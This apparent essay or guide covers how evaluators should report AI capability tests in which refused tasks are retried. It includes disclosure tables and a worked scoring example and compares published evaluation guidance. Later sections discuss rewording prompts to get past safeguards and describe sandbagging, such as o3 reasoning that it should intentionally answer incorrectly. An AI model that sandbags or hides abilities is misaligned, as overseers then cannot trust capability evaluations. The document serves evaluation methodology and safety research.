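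Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, make a point about token limits that also applies to refusals. If a test aims to measure general hacking ability, a limit that stops the agent early makes the score inaccurate. If it aims to measure one model with one agent program and one token limit, the score is accurate but may not predict performance elsewhere.

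### What a report must disclose

Whichever score they choose, evaluators who retry refused tasks should report eight things:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Detector | The method, the instructions and the exact version of any scanner model; its false alarms and misses on transcripts that people have labelled |
| Trigger and cap | Which kinds of refusal lead to a retry; the maximum number of retries per step and per sample; how to count samples that still end in a refusal |
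| Changes | Every change to the prompt, context, settings or safeguards, and its effect on tasks that the model already accepted |
| Attempts | The planned attempts per task and, separately, the number of retries for each model |
| Refusal rates | Rates before and after the retries, for each subject |
| Answering model | Which model produced each answer, and how many tasks involved a fallback |
| Dates | When the first attempts and the retries took place |
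| Timing of the rule | Whether the evaluators fixed the retry rule before they saw any results, and any later departures from it |

The scanner model is on the list because two models can apply the same instructions differently. Kirgis and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same rubric for finding faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark with 50 tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, but the researchers' own check found only 25 faulty ones. By that check, 12 of GPT-5's flags and 9 of Sonnet 4.5's were wrong. Human reviewers can also disagree. A separate team at Amazon had checked the same tasks by hand, and its verdicts matched the researchers' on only 41 of the 50.

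Reports can also easily omit details about the scanner. In Inspect, evaluators can set the scanner model through an environment variable, a setting stored on their own system, so the command that started the test may not show it. UK AISI's software stores scanner findings separately from the evaluation log, so evaluators who publish only the log leave out the evidence for their refusal rates.

Quoting a few striking refusals does not replace reporting the refusal rates. Dubois and colleagues advise researchers to base conclusions on statistics for the whole set of transcripts and to use examples only as illustrations. Rates by subject are particularly useful because a model can refuse almost everything in one subject and still have a low overall rate.

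Some details are too sensitive to publish, such as the wording of a prompt that gets past a filter, which could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues let developers omit such details if they share them with at least one outside body, such as a government AI institute. The report can still include the number of retries, the time spent on them and their effect on accuracy.

Evaluators who fix the retry rule in advance can still respond to surprises. If an unexpected filter blocks a third of the samples, they can add a new kind of retry and report its result separately, as an exploratory finding. Readers then know that the evaluators chose the new retry after seeing some scores.

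### A worked report

Suppose that a model attempts 70 of 100 tasks and solves 35. The evaluators reword the 30 refused tasks and try each of them once more. The model attempts 20 of these and solves 8. Their report would contain these figures:

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First-attempt score | 35 of 100 | 35% |
| After-retry score | 43 of 100 | 43% |
| Success on attempted tasks | 43 of 90 | 48% |
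| Bounds if the model had attempted everything | 43 to 53 of 100 | 43% to 53% |
| Refusal rate before and after | 30 and 10 of 100 | 30%, then 10% |

The 35% applies to a product that shows refusals to its users and never retries. Using the 48% to estimate ability means assuming that the model would solve the ten remaining tasks as often as the others, an assumption the bounds don't need.

Before the retries, the model had solved 50% of the tasks it attempted. Including the retried tasks lowered the figure to 48%, because the model solved only 40% of them. The new wording, the difficulty of the refused tasks, or chance could explain the difference, since 8 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 61%.

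The bounds reflect only the uncertainty from the ten remaining refusals. To generalise from these 100 tasks to similar ones, the evaluators also have to allow for chance in the selection of tasks. The range then runs from 34%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval around 43%, to 62%, the upper end of the interval around 53%.

A breakdown by subject could look like this:

| Subject | Tasks | Refused at first | Refused after retry | Solved at first | Solved after retry | Bounds |
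|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 40 | 2 | 0 | 24 | 25 | 62.5% |
| Cryptography | 30 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Malware | 30 | 20 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 20% to 53% |

All ten remaining refusals are on malware tasks. The overall bounds are 10 points apart, but the malware bounds are 33 points apart. A reader who cares mainly about malware would learn much less from this test than the overall figures suggest.

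A short statement can cover the rest of the list:

> The evaluators fixed the retry rule on 3 November, before the first run. A scanner checked every transcript for refusals; the appendix gives its model version and instructions. Two people read the 30 transcripts it flagged and agreed that all were refusals. They also read the 35 failures it did not flag and found no refusals. The evaluators retried each refused task once, using the wording in the appendix. With the same wording, the model solved 34 of the 70 tasks it had already accepted, compared with 35 under the original wording. The evaluators had planned one attempt per task, and no other model attempted the tasks. They ran the first attempts on 10 November and the retries on 11 November.

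Suppose the people who check the transcripts decide that 5 of the 30 samples the scanner flagged were ordinary failures, and that 2 of the 8 new successes came from retrying those 5. Without these two successes, the after-retry score is 41%, with bounds of 41% to 51%. The evaluators should publish the corrected figures alongside the original ones, so that readers can see how much the scanner's mistakes affected the results.

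### What published guidance asks for

Of the published guidance on testing AI models, three documents overlap most with this list. STREAM, from August 2025, is a checklist for developers' public reports. Kirgis and colleagues offer four principles for analysing agent transcripts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU.

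| Item | McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | International Network | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector and its validation | Only for models that grade answers | Check scanners against human labels | Check against human labels, preferably on held-out transcripts |
| Trigger and retry cap | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Changes made | Elicitation methods and efforts to bypass safeguards | Each change, the reason for it and its effect | Visible in released logs |
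| Attempts per task | Number of runs | Number of trials | Visible in released logs |
| Refusal rates | Number of refused items, where relevant | Not covered | How often a behaviour occurs in successes and in failures |
| Answering model | Version tested | Version and provider | Visible in released logs |
| Rule fixed in advance | Whether developers registered in advance what would disprove their conclusions | Advance registration, and separate data for tuning | Choose the purpose of the analysis first |

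None of the three documents sets a rule for when to retry a refused task, when to stop, or how to report the scores before and after retrying. They also don't cover fallback, which Anthropic introduced after the two earlier documents came out.

STREAM addresses refusals most directly. At a minimum, developers must state which safeguards were active in each test and whether they tried to bypass them. For full credit, they must also describe how thorough those efforts were, or explain why they made none, for example because the model refused nothing. Where refusals affected the test, McCaslin and colleagues suggest stating the number of items refused, but their own sample wording for such a case mentions only "a high refusal rate", without giving the rate, and 12 extra hours spent trying to get past the safeguards.

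Another sample passage in STREAM describes retries that could inflate a score. An imaginary developer generates five responses to each question and keeps the best. Questions that still score low receive up to three more responses, with varied wording, so the trigger is a low score, not a refusal. If each response independently has a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right rises from 67% with five responses to 83% with eight. This description would meet STREAM's standard, because STREAM assesses how well developers report a test, not how well they designed it.

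The International Network treats changing prompts to reduce refusals as a legitimate way to look for the upper limit of a model's ability, provided that evaluators record each change and its effect. It also tells them to develop the changes on different tasks from those in the final test. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final result.

With 100 tasks, that split leaves only 20 to 30 for the final test. At a refusal rate of 30%, the model would refuse just six to nine of those, so the result would be very uncertain. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more, so evaluators with a small benchmark might develop their modified prompts using tasks from elsewhere. Identical retries require no tuning, so evaluators can use them on every task.

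The Network also says that scoring should be the same for every model, while prompts may differ if the aim is to bring out each model's best performance. For refusals, this would mean using the same detector, trigger and retry cap for all models, even if the modified wording varies. The guide mostly leaves agent tests to other publications, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. In a footnote, the Network acknowledges that no robust method exists for avoiding unintended refusals and recommends analysing logs to find them.

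Kirgis and colleagues list refusals scored as failures among the reasons a test may underestimate ability. But their case study shows how repairing a test can introduce a new bias. When they excluded the 25 faulty tasks from τ-Bench Airline, the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five runs rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They applied their automated rubric only to failed runs, however, so it could not catch faults that let an agent pass wrongly. Evaluators who look for scanner errors only among refused tasks would similarly miss errors in the other tasks.

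UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that the institute's researchers follow. They establish a baseline, run a pilot study, and report negative results as well as positive ones. The post covers elicitation in general and doesn't mention refusals, but these practices suit retries well. The first-attempt score is a natural baseline, and a changed prompt that failed to overcome any refusals is a negative result worth reporting.

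The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance called AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the first public draft until 31 March 2026, and the International Network built its guide partly on that draft. The draft's first two practices are to define a test's objectives and to select benchmarks that meet them. In its comments, Princeton University argued that accuracy is not a sufficient objective and that evaluators should also measure reliability. For a model that refuses unpredictably, this could include reporting how often it attempts a task rather than refusing it when the same task is run repeatedly.

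*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance in other ways.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code's rules on elicitation. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation and match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way developers expect customers to use it. These last two requirements can call for different scores, because a skilled attacker might get past the safeguards. Evaluators would need to retry refused tasks or remove the safeguards to account for such an attacker,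 but would leave the refusals in when measuring expected use. The rules give examples of suitable methods, such as fine-tuning and prompt engineering, but developers still have to decide how to treat a refusal.

According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories to the Code must also normally have independent outside experts assess their models, and must give those experts access to the versions with the fewest safety measures. This access would let them measure ability directly instead of estimating it from retries. The requirement has exceptions, for example when a developer has made reasonable efforts but cannot find suitable evaluators.

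Developers' reports have often omitted the relevant details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM reporting standard. None of the three gave full details of elicitation or stated concretely what results would disprove its conclusions. All three predate STREAM, so the comparison shows what developers chose to publish without a common standard.

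Test conditions can change how two models compare. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for a single correct answer. When the test's designers asked the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report could have concluded that the newer model was no better. An undisclosed retry rule could likewise hide or create a difference between two models.

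### When elicitation can bound risk

Developers sometimes want to show that a model's dangerous abilities don't exceed a certain level. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines what they would have to prove. Neither an after-retry score nor the upper bound calculated from it is enough by itself.

The upper bound of 53% in the worked example limits how much ability could be hidden by the remaining refusals under these test conditions. It does not limit what an attacker could achieve, because it assumes that the model would still fail the 47 tasks it attempted without success. An attacker with better tools or a larger budget might solve some of those too. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study of cybersecurity agents whose performance kept rising as their budgets grew to 50 million tokens, 20 times the budget in UK AISI's study of refusals. UK AISI also points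 to research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

One of the two sources of danger Redwood Research describes is a person who modifies the model or prompts it skilfully. To put an upper limit on that risk, the testers must be at least as capable as the people they represent. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, would probably be more capable than any terrorist working alone. By this standard, evaluators who retry each refusal three times can't represent an attacker who would try a thousand times. They could compensate by testing a version of the model without safeguards, since the attacker would then gain nothing from extra attempts to get past refusals.

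Such a bound also becomes outdated, because attackers can achieve more with the same model as methods for improving models advance. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can repeat the tests and respond if the danger grows. If it publishes the model's weights, it would have to anticipate everything that outside researchers might later discover, which Redwood Research considers probably impossible.

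The other source of danger is that the model itself might perform better in real use than it did in the test. Redwood Research gives several possible reasons, including a leftover aversion to harmful tasks and sandbagging. An aversion to harm would probably show up across many tasks, so general training to be helpful should remove most of it. But sandbagging could be confined to the few tasks that matter most, and general training might never affect it. Removing refusals therefore deals with the aversion but can leave the sandbagging in place.

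Redwood Research describes three kinds of evidence that a model isn't sandbagging: it can't work out how to sandbag, its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and it does well and badly on the tasks one would expect. When Redwood Research published this argument, it judged that language models could barely reason about how to sandbag. That is no longer safe to assume, because Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which o3 reasoned that it should "intentionally answer incorrectly" to avoid a penalty for doing too well on science questions.

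Unreported refusals weaken the other two kinds of evidence, which now matter more. If a new model scores far below the trend on malware tasks, it might be sandbagging, or a filter might have blocked it. Readers can rule out the filter if evaluators report refusals by subject.

Fine-tuning on dangerous tasks could remove sandbagging, but only if the model also sandbags on the tasks used for training. Redwood Research gives the example of a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model sandbags only on collusion with other AI systems, and that task is in the test set, the training won't correct it. Training on the test tasks creates the opposite problem, because the model may learn an ability it didn't have before.

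Training also depends on people being able to recognise or demonstrate good work, but models may do best with strategies that people wouldn't use. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to imitate the experts might therefore do worse than it could, and the developer would mistake the result for the limit of the agent's ability.

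The evaluators in the worked example can claim that one rewording raised the score from 35% to 43%. To claim that no attacker could get the model above 60%, they would have to specify the attacker's skills, budget and access, show that their own efforts were at least as good as that attacker's would be, and give evidence that the model was not holding back.
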